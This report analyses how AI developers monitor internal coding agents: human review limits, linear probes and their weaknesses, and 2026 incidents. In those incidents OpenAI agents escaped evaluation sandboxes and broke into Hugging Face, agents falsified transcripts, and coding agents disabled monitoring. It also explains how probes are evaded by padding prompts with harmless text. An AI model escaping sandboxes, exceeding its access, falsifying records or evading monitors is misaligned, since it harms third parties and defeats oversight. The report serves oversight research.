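The study is limited because Anthropic published it in support of a change to its product, and the testers had less to lose than engineers working on their own systems. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were obviously dangerous, so 13.6% is low even for people with little at stake. In real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference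 is consistent with the study's result, but users who choose different modes may give their agents different work.

How human review compares with the classifier depends on the reviewer and the cases. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded what the user had authorised. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action, and advised against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

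### How well people oversee coding agents

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were visible to anyone who read the prompt. Errors in an agent's finished work can be much harder to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, it made an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it made an error that the checks did not detect, so participants could find it only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests.

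Participants fixed the silent errors in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%, although they knew from the start that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 79% of the cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't use its reviewers' confidence as evidence of good oversight.

Expertise and time spent were better predictors of whether participants caught the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone on fixing the error, so this doesn't prove that longer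 reviews catch more. But if a company reported that its reviewers spent 20 seconds on each substantial change, readers would have good reason to doubt that the reviewers caught subtle errors.

A recent failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the result raises a problem for planted-error tests. Reviewers who learn that they have just missed a planted error may become more careful for a while, and the company would then be measuring people who had just been warned.

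Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for agents that browse the web and use a computer. Users must approve irreversible actions and can edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. In the first study, people working with agents completed 31 attempts at three tasks and got 16 wrong. In one case, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the order contained only two of them.

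For the last study, the researchers built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A developer should therefore disclose whether its reviewers see independent evidence, such as network logs, or only the agent's own account.

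These experiments are a rough guide to oversight inside a frontier developer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, notes that controlled research on oversight mostly relies on artificial tasks. Professional reviewers know their own systems and have more reason to care about them. They also review far more material than laboratory volunteers do, and they do it for months.

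### What happens when there is too much to review

The invented monitor in the previous section produced 1,009 alerts from a million transcripts, 9 of them real. If each alert takes 10 minutes to review, one person would need about 168 hours, or just over four 40-hour weeks, to review them all. If the company's agents produced a million transcripts a day, it would need about 21 people reviewing alerts for eight hours every day. If it instead gave one reviewer a single week for all 1,009 alerts, she could spend only 2.4 minutes on each, and the company could still report that a person reviewed every alert. If she dismissed them all unread, she would be right 99% of the time but miss all 9 real ones.

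He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, as AI greatly increased the amount of code to review. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to code) that each engineer completed with the help of AI. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

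The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which people wrote comments also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. If the company had published only the 68% figure, readers would not have known that most of those reviews left no record beyond an approval. Some of these approvals probably followed a careful review of good code, but nobody can tell how many without planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

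The loss of human review may have done little harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measures miss many defects and incidents. The measures are even weaker evidence about sabotage, because developers reverse changes that visibly break something, and a capable saboteur would try to avoid visible damage. The company was also not a frontier developer, and because it adopted AI enthusiastically, its reviewers' workload may have risen more steeply than at similar firms.

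The load at frontier developers is much larger. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic published in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions over the month. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total.

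At five seconds each, people would have needed about 1.4 million hours to make those billion decisions, a month's work for nearly 9,000 full-time staff. No developer is likely to pay for this, and the study of permission prompts suggests the staff would be bad at it anyway. At this scale, people can approve only a small, selected share of agents' actions. A useful report would specify which actions, such as changes to the monitoring system or the release of data outside the company.

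People also review few alerts. According to Mint, a second system, which examines agents' work afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people. If each review took 10 minutes, those 50 would take a little over eight hours a week, while all 100,000 would take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than 400 full-time reviewers. Anthropic's human review is feasible because automated systems discard or settle 99.95% of the flags, so its value depends heavily on whether they choose the right 50. Anthropic could test this by having people read a random sample of the rest, and could publish how many serious cases they found.

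Automated help does not seem to remove the burden on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written code. Its interviews suggest that teams often adopt AI review because they are already struggling with that volume.

### Who reviews changes to the training pipeline?

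Human review probably matters most for the code that trains the next model, because an error or sabotage there could affect every later use of that model. This is why one of the four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues put first is the share of changes to this code that human experts review.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it can take effect. In a retrospective analysis, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's public service. The figures Anthropic has released give the coverage and rough detection rate of an AI reviewer, but they don't show what share of changes a human expert also reads, or how that share differs for training code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over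 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes this share more important to know.

Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. According to Mint, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. An outsider can't tell whether the supervisor reads every line of the result or only glances at a chart.

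Public code gives a rough idea of what the missing figure might be. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The typical review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

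Among people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. This group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, so part of the difference probably reflects who they are and which projects they work on. Companies may also review their private training code much more strictly than the code they publish. Still, the decline is a reason not to assume that human review keeps up as agents write more of the code.

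### Can a nominal reviewer do harm?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) disputes that a weak human check is better than none. He surveyed some 40 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found evidence that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that such a policy can legitimise a flawed system, because officials can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the system is fit for use.

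Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* similarly warns that companies can set up a review department instead of seriously considering a technology's risks, which shifts the burden to reviewers who have little power. A frontier developer could do the same with its internal agents by using human approval to justify giving them wide access to company systems. If its staff caught dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, the approval requirement would make the agents more dangerous by making that access seem acceptable.

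*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives good reasons why somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it works. Agents can take damaging or irreversible actions, developers can't test every possible sequence of actions in advance, and people who check only the final output miss errors. But these reasons don't show that people supervise well, and an automated classifier could do much of the judging.

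The experiments suggest that human performance depends on conditions a company can change. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. This suggests that feedback helps, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. Advanced programmers succeeded more often, and Claude Code's users paid closer attention to plans, which suggests that a company would do better to give skilled reviewers fewer and more important decisions.

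Green's objection therefore applies most strongly to a company that offers the requirement itself as evidence of safety, and much less to one that tests its reviewers with realistic planted errors, publishes the results and limits its agents' access if the results are poor.

### Effective oversight in EU law

The EU's AI Act goes further than most company reports in describing what a human overseer must be able to do. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

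- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate.

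This definition excludes a reviewer who can't understand the system or stop it, so it is a useful standard for judging a developer's claims about oversight. However, it sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch, and overseers can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. The participants who missed most of the silent errors knew that the automatic checks were incomplete. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines another difficulty, how the Act divides responsibility for this bias between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it.

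Article 14 applies to systems in sensitive fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, and to AI in certain regulated products. It would not normally cover a frontier developer's internal coding agents, though it could cover a model that screened the developer's job applicants. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. In its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

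## What does a linear probe measure, and what can a report about one show?

A linear probe works from the model's internal activations, whereas most of the monitors and human reviewers described so far work from what an agent writes and does. The probe therefore takes very little compute to run, and it may pick up something that doesn't appear in the transcript. But it measures only how closely the activations resemble those in its training examples, so readers need to know what those examples were and how often the probe is wrong on other inputs.

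### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers. In the open models used in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), these lists contain 3,584 to 5,120 numbers.

To train a probe, a developer labels a set of examples as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. An algorithm then finds a weight for each activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones. The model doesn't change. A few hundred examples can be enough, and Tsatsos used 450.

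Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, describe the usual way to score a new example. In simplified notation, it is:

probability = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns any score s into a number between 0 and 1.

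Suppose a model had only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had w = (0.8, 0.4, −0.6) and b = −0.5. The score would be 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, and sigmoid(0.4) is about 0.60. The probe would flag this example at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The developer can choose the threshold after training, so two companies could use identical probes and flag very different amounts of traffic.

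Training adjusts the weights in small steps. If the example above were harmless, the algorithm would lower the weight on the first activation, which had raised the score most, and change the other weights in proportion to their activations. With a step size of 0.1, one step would reduce the probability from 0.60 to 0.51. The algorithm repeats this over all the examples until further steps bring little improvement.

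The result is a probability only for data like the training set. If half of the training examples were harmful, a result of 0.60 would mean odds of 1.5 to 1 that a transcript is harmful. If only one transcript in 100,000 were harmful in real use, the same evidence would imply a chance of roughly 1 in 67,000.

A linear probe also adds up the contribution of each activation separately, so it can't represent a case in which one activation is a sign of harm when another is high and a sign of innocence otherwise. Oldfield and colleagues therefore add terms that multiply activations together, and compute them only when the linear score is uncertain. On some models this improved accuracy by up to 10% for particular categories of harmful prompt, which suggests that a linear probe leaves some of the available information unused.

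### Combining the scores of many tokens

A prompt contains many tokens, and the probe has to produce one score for all of them. The simplest method is to average the token scores, but this works badly when only a small part of the prompt is harmful. Suppose each of the 10 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is −0.94, so the probe misses the same request. An attacker could therefore evade the probe by adding enough harmless text.

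If the probe used the highest score instead of the average, it would catch the request in both prompts. But long harmless prompts would then cause false alarms, because with so many tokens, one is likely to score high by accident. If each harmless token had a one in a million chance of scoring high, a prompt of a million tokens would have a 63% chance of causing a false alarm. Developers therefore use compromises, such as the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, or an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

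Probes take little computation because the model has already computed the activations. A linear probe on 5,120 activations needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a separate language model reading the same text would need billions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that monitoring every interaction with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running the first. They put the cost of their probes at less than one ten-thousandth of a language model's. A company can therefore afford to run probes on all its traffic, so full coverage by probes is a much less impressive claim than full coverage by a reviewing model.

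### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested each probe on nine sets of prompts. Four sets were harmless: ordinary short requests, ordinary requests inside very long prompts full of code, innocent questions about security, and innocent conversations about security. The other five contained attacks: short requests, requests hidden in long prompts, conversations that gradually became malicious, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

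The training data included short prompts and conversations, but no long prompts, jailbreaks or rewritten attacks. This let the researchers measure how well the probes handled unfamiliar material. The table compares some of the probes' results with those of language models that read the prompt.

| | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, escalating conversations | Missed, rewritten attacks | Weighted error |
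|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Selected new design | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
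| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 33.87% | 2.21% |

The linear probe that averaged its scores missed almost every long attack. If Google had tested it only on short prompts, it could have reported a recall of 86% for a safeguard that anyone could evade with a large block of code. The linear probe with a moving average caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged 75% of the innocent conversations about security.

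The weighted error in the last column hides failures like these. Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and a product that keeps blocking ordinary requests isn't very useful. This weighting is reasonable for a product, but it means a probe can miss 99% of long attacks and still have a weighted error of about 6%. A developer that publishes a single combined score should publish the separate rates too.

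The new designs first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, so they are activation probes but not linear ones. One design, MultiMax, applies several learned scoring rules and keeps the highest-scoring token for each. A version with 20 rules missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected another design for further experiments. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

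Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. Its weighted error was slightly lower, at 2.38%, but it cost 22 times as much to train. An automated search through about 2,500 designs produced one with an error of 2.53%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the selected design's. The choice of design mattered much more than the random starting point for training. When they trained each kind of probe from 100 starting points, picking the best one usually made only a small difference.

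In the paper's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro outperformed every probe, although the text says that one of the new probes outperformed all the language models. A fairer conclusion is that the best probes came close to Flash and Pro at a tiny fraction of the cost, and did better than the smaller Flash Lite.

A probe paired with a language model, Flash, had a lower error than either alone, with Flash deciding about 8% of cases. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and passes the uncertain ones to the language model to classify. One pairing also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap. The weakness is that the language model never receives an attack to which the probe gives a confidently low score.

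The selected probe still missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. They also tested only users' prompts, not what a model writes or does as an agent. Google has since drawn on this research to deploy probes in its public Gemini products. But the published error rates come from the research probes, so they are only a rough guide to how the deployed ones perform.

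### Moving a probe to a new model

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a developer that replaces the model has to decide whether the old probe is still good enough. Tsatsos tested this with four open base models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors trained from it: a chat model and a reasoning model that had learned from the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

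The training prompts came from XSTest, a set that pairs safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model and applied it unchanged to both successors. Tsatsos measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

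The base models' probes had AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931. On the successor models, these changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, unseen in training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The probes kept their accuracy even though further training had rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe activations by 17° to 35°. This may be partly because activation changes at right angles to a probe's weights don't affect its score. Auditors should therefore test an old probe on the new model rather than infer its accuracy from how far the activations have moved.

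A probe's threshold can stop working even if its AUC stays the same. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.8 and 0.9, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 separates them. If all four scores fell by 0.3, the harmful prompts would still rank above the harmless ones, so the AUC would still be 1, but the probe would no longer flag any of the prompts.

Something similar happened when Tsatsos tested the probes on a second dataset. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second dataset. With their default threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

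On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts, although their AUCs had barely changed. Tsatsos directly shows only that thresholds don't carry over between datasets, but this rise suggests they may not carry over between models either. A developer that kept its probe and threshold after upgrading its model could get many more false alarms.

Frontier developers should be careful about relying on the result. Tsatsos, an independent researcher working alone, studied small models from two families and one recipe for making reasoning models. The study excludes models trained by reinforcement learning alone, because the available ones had hardly changed from their base models. All the successors also descended from the model on which the probe was trained. Earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), which Tsatsos cites, detected models deliberately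 trained to misbehave after a trigger. Their method carried over between such models only when they shared a base model.

### A correlate or an intention?

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones, which may not be harm itself. If most harmful examples contain words like "bomb" and "poison", the probe may detect the words. To test for this, Tsatsos trained a simple classifier on the text of the prompts alone. On XSTest, the classifier's AUC was 0.728, well below the probes' scores, so the probes were detecting something beyond the vocabulary. On the second set, the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored from 0.669 to 0.840, but for one model the difference was too small to be clear.

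Wang and colleagues (2026), whose work Tsatsos summarises, report a stronger negative result. They found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and on the way people phrase instructions. Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data. Unless a company's report compares its probe with a word-counting classifier, readers can't tell whether the probe adds anything to a keyword filter.

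A monitor of internal agents needs to detect a model's own bad intentions, which is also harder than detecting a harmful request. Two studies from 2025 raised hopes that probes could help. As Kramár and colleagues describe them, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed that probes can reliably detect latent intent to deceive, and McKenzie and colleagues showed that they can reliably detect high-stakes interactions, meaning conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes often worked earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. McKenzie and colleagues also used probes as a first check that took little compute, before a language model, and introduced the method of taking the highest average over a short run of tokens, which the selected Gemini design adapts.

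The later Gemini results support part of this. They confirm that a low-compute probe and a language model work well together, but they also show how badly a probe can fail when the data change. A deception probe trained on short, staged lies might well miss an agent that misleads its supervisors over several hours of coding. That would need testing, because the Gemini study covered users' requests, not dishonest models.

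Reward hacking is a closer test of a model's own conduct. In September, the interpretability company Goodfire announced probes that detect an internal signal accompanying the behaviour (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). According to Tsatsos, the probes were trained on synthetic examples but also worked in evaluation environments outside their training data. This makes it less likely that the probes had learned a quirk of one test.

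Goodfire's title claims more than this evidence shows. An internal signal that accompanies cheating may be a sign that the model represents its actions as cheating. The signal could also come from something that often occurs with cheating, such as unusually close attention to how a task is scored. An honest agent whose job is to fix a faulty scoring program would also pay close attention to scoring.

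Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the direction plays some part in causing the behaviour. Even this wouldn't establish an intention in the ordinary sense of a plan that the model would pursue by other means if the first attempt failed. A company should therefore report that its probe flags, for example, 80% of staged deceptions, not that it detects the intent to deceive.

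A probe that detects only a correlate of its target can still be a good alarm. A smoke detector detects smoke rather than danger, but it is useful because its makers know what sets it off. Probes also have an advantage over monitors that depend on written records, because editing a transcript does not change the activations the model has already produced. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that, in the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

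Henry argues from this that developers should examine what a model computes as well as what it writes. The argument is sound but limited. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which warned in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting as agents over long chains of thought. A monitor of internal agents has to work under these conditions.

### OpenAI's probes and the random 5%

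OpenAI sets its first-layer probes to flag liberally because missing a harmful case may be much worse than flagging a harmless one. A reviewing model has to read each flagged case, so a false alarm uses some computing, but the later layers would normally never see a harmful case that the probes missed.

This is also why the reviewing model checks a random 5% of unflagged traffic. A probe learns from examples, and nobody has examples of a kind of misbehaviour they haven't noticed. According to Diario TI, the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. A random sample doesn't depend on what the probes have learned, so it can reveal kinds of misbehaviour missing from the training data.

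The sample is small, so it can easily miss rare failures. If the probes missed 10 instances of a new kind of misbehaviour, there is about a 60% chance that none of them would be in the sample. If they missed 100, that chance is below 1%.

OpenAI could also use the sample to estimate the probes' recall. Suppose that in one month the later stages confirm 90 harmful cases among those the probes flagged, and 2 in the random sample. Since the sample covers a twentieth of the unflagged traffic, the probes probably missed about 40 harmful cases, which would make their recall 90 out of 130, or 69%. But with only two cases in the sample, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to about 145, putting recall between 95% and 38%. The estimate would also be too high if the reviewing model failed to recognise some of the harmful cases in the sample. OpenAI would need to combine several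 months of data to get a useful figure, and to start again whenever it changed the probes or the model.

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI exempts frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic from this layer because of the probes' sensitivity. OpenAI therefore doesn't depend on probes for some of its most sensitive work, which is reasonable while it is still finding out what they miss. Press accounts of OpenAI's post don't give the probes' recall or false-positive rate, which would be most useful for the traffic the probes do screen.

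### What a useful probe report contains

A developer could report the essential facts about a probe in less than a page. The Gemini study is a good example of how to report most of them, although it is a research paper and not a report on a safeguard in use.

| What to report | Why readers need it | What the Gemini study gives |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and layer | The weights fit one model's activations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a layer near the middle |
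| Training data | The probe detects what resembles its examples | The kinds of prompt and how the researchers obtained them |
| Threshold | It determines what the probe flags | The rule for choosing it |
| Error rates at that threshold | They show what the probe misses and how many false alarms it causes | Rates for nine separate test sets |
| Results on unfamiliar data | Real traffic differs from the training data | Results on long prompts, jailbreaks and rewritten attacks |
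| Comparison with classifiers that read only the text | It shows whether the activations add anything | Three language models |
| Date of last recalibration | The model and its traffic change | Nothing, since the study is a one-off test |

The error rates are more informative than the threshold. A threshold of 0.7 on one probe may be stricter than 0.9 on another, because the scores depend on the training data. The developer should still record the threshold so that an assessor can check that the probe in use has the same one as in the test. If the developer raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 after testing, perhaps to reduce false alarms for reviewers, the published recall would be too high.

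An AUC can't replace the error rates either. Tsatsos' probes ranked prompts about as well on the new models as on the old ones, but flagged many more harmless prompts at the same threshold. A report that gave only the AUC would not have shown the change. However, the worst error rates may have to stay confidential. If Google had published the 99% failure rate on long prompts while it was using that probe, it would have shown attackers how to evade it.

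The date matters because recalibration takes little work but is easy to forget. A developer can set a new threshold by running new labelled examples through the current model, without retraining the probe. A short statement that the developer recalibrates its probes for every new model, including what data it uses, would be more reassuring than a high recall figure from the year before.

### Why outsiders can't rerun a probe

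An outsider can rerun a probe on an open model, because anyone can download the model's weights and compute the activations. Tsatsos published the code and results, so a reader could repeat the study. A closed model normally returns only text. If Google or OpenAI published a probe's weights and threshold, outsiders would know w and b in the formula but not the activations, h, so they couldn't compute the probe's scores.

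An outsider can't test the developer's probe by running it on an open model's activations. The two models' lists of activations may differ in length, and even if the lengths matched, the same position would represent something different in each model. The outsider could train a new probe on the open model, but the error rates they measured would be for that probe, not the developer's.

Outsiders can send prompts to a public product and see which ones it blocks. This is a useful test of the protections as a whole, but it doesn't reveal whether the probe, the language model behind it or the model's own training stopped a request. Outsiders can't run even this test on probes that monitor internal agents. They would need access to the activations, or a developer willing to run their examples through the model and return the scores.

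Past events are harder still to check, because the activations disappear unless the developer saves them. Saving one layer's activations for a million-token transcript would take about 10 gigabytes if the layer has 5,120 activations per token, stored at two bytes each. A developer that saves only the text needs the original model to recompute the activations. METR's investigators could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. If that is still true, nobody can train a probe on that model's activations to test whether it would have caught the attack.

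## Did published reports reveal the gaps behind the 2026 incidents?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier reports on their safeguards did not reveal the gaps behind four incidents in 2026, though little in the reports was false. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, another of its models escaped from a training environment in September, and in October its coding agents disabled alerts or removed monitoring during ordinary work. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had attacked real companies from test environments that should have had no internet access. The earlier reports mostly described the monitoring of internal coding agents, but most of the incidents began elsewhere.

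### OpenAI's claim of 99.9% coverage

In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it monitored its internal coding agents. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of their traffic went unmonitored. The system had run for five months and examined tens of millions of transcripts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real conversation had triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate alerts, many of them in deliberate tests by OpenAI staff.

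The 99.9% was a share of coding traffic only, so it excluded the evaluations in which OpenAI measured how well its newest models could hack. A careful reader might have noticed the word "coding", but could not have known how much risky activity the figure left out. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it had historically concentrated its monitoring on coding use rather than research workloads. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, adds that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

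OpenAI may have overstated its monitoring coverage even for coding agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the monitoring as it stood in July. They estimated that OpenAI's system could review only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. That would leave 6% to 25% unmonitored, or 60 to 250 times the share OpenAI had reported. Diario TI reports that they also found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

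These estimates concern later months and perhaps a different set of agents, so they do not prove that the March figure was wrong when OpenAI published it. But OpenAI wrote in August that before the incident it had monitored "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use, a phrase few people would use for 99.9%.

### Hugging Face: missing monitors and early warnings

The July incident began during evaluations of hacking ability. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the company had reduced the model's safeguards to measure its full abilities. The agents got out of their isolated environment, and between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

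OpenAI ran these evaluations without its misalignment monitors and without several safeguards that it uses for customers, including its safety classifiers and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. The evaluations also lacked the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later tested adding these, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Someone who had read about the safeguards on OpenAI's products would have had no reason to suspect that they were missing from tests of the models that were best at hacking.

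The missing monitors do not fully explain the incident, because OpenAI had received warnings from other sources. The table draws on its technical report.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
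| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service | The company rebuilt the service and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | The company stopped the evaluations and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

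The break-in began two weeks after the June alert and more than six weeks after the first observation. Hugging Face had already announced the attack by the time of the 19 July alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company conceded some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

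The case therefore involved both missing coverage and a slow response. Better misalignment monitors might not have helped if staff had treated their alerts as they treated the one in June. A report that gave only the monitors' coverage and recall would not have shown the slow response.

On 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, it also released *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about problems with another internal deployment. In a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI wrote that it could identify the problems and pause access "because the deployment was limited and monitored". This may well have been true of that deployment. But a reader would reasonably have inferred that OpenAI monitored its riskiest internal models in general, and the next day's disclosure showed that it did not.

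### What the replay shows

OpenAI has since run the recorded activity through its newer monitors. In August it wrote that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In October it specified that the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI points out that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation. METR and Redwood did not assess the newer monitors because their review covered the system only up to 21 July.

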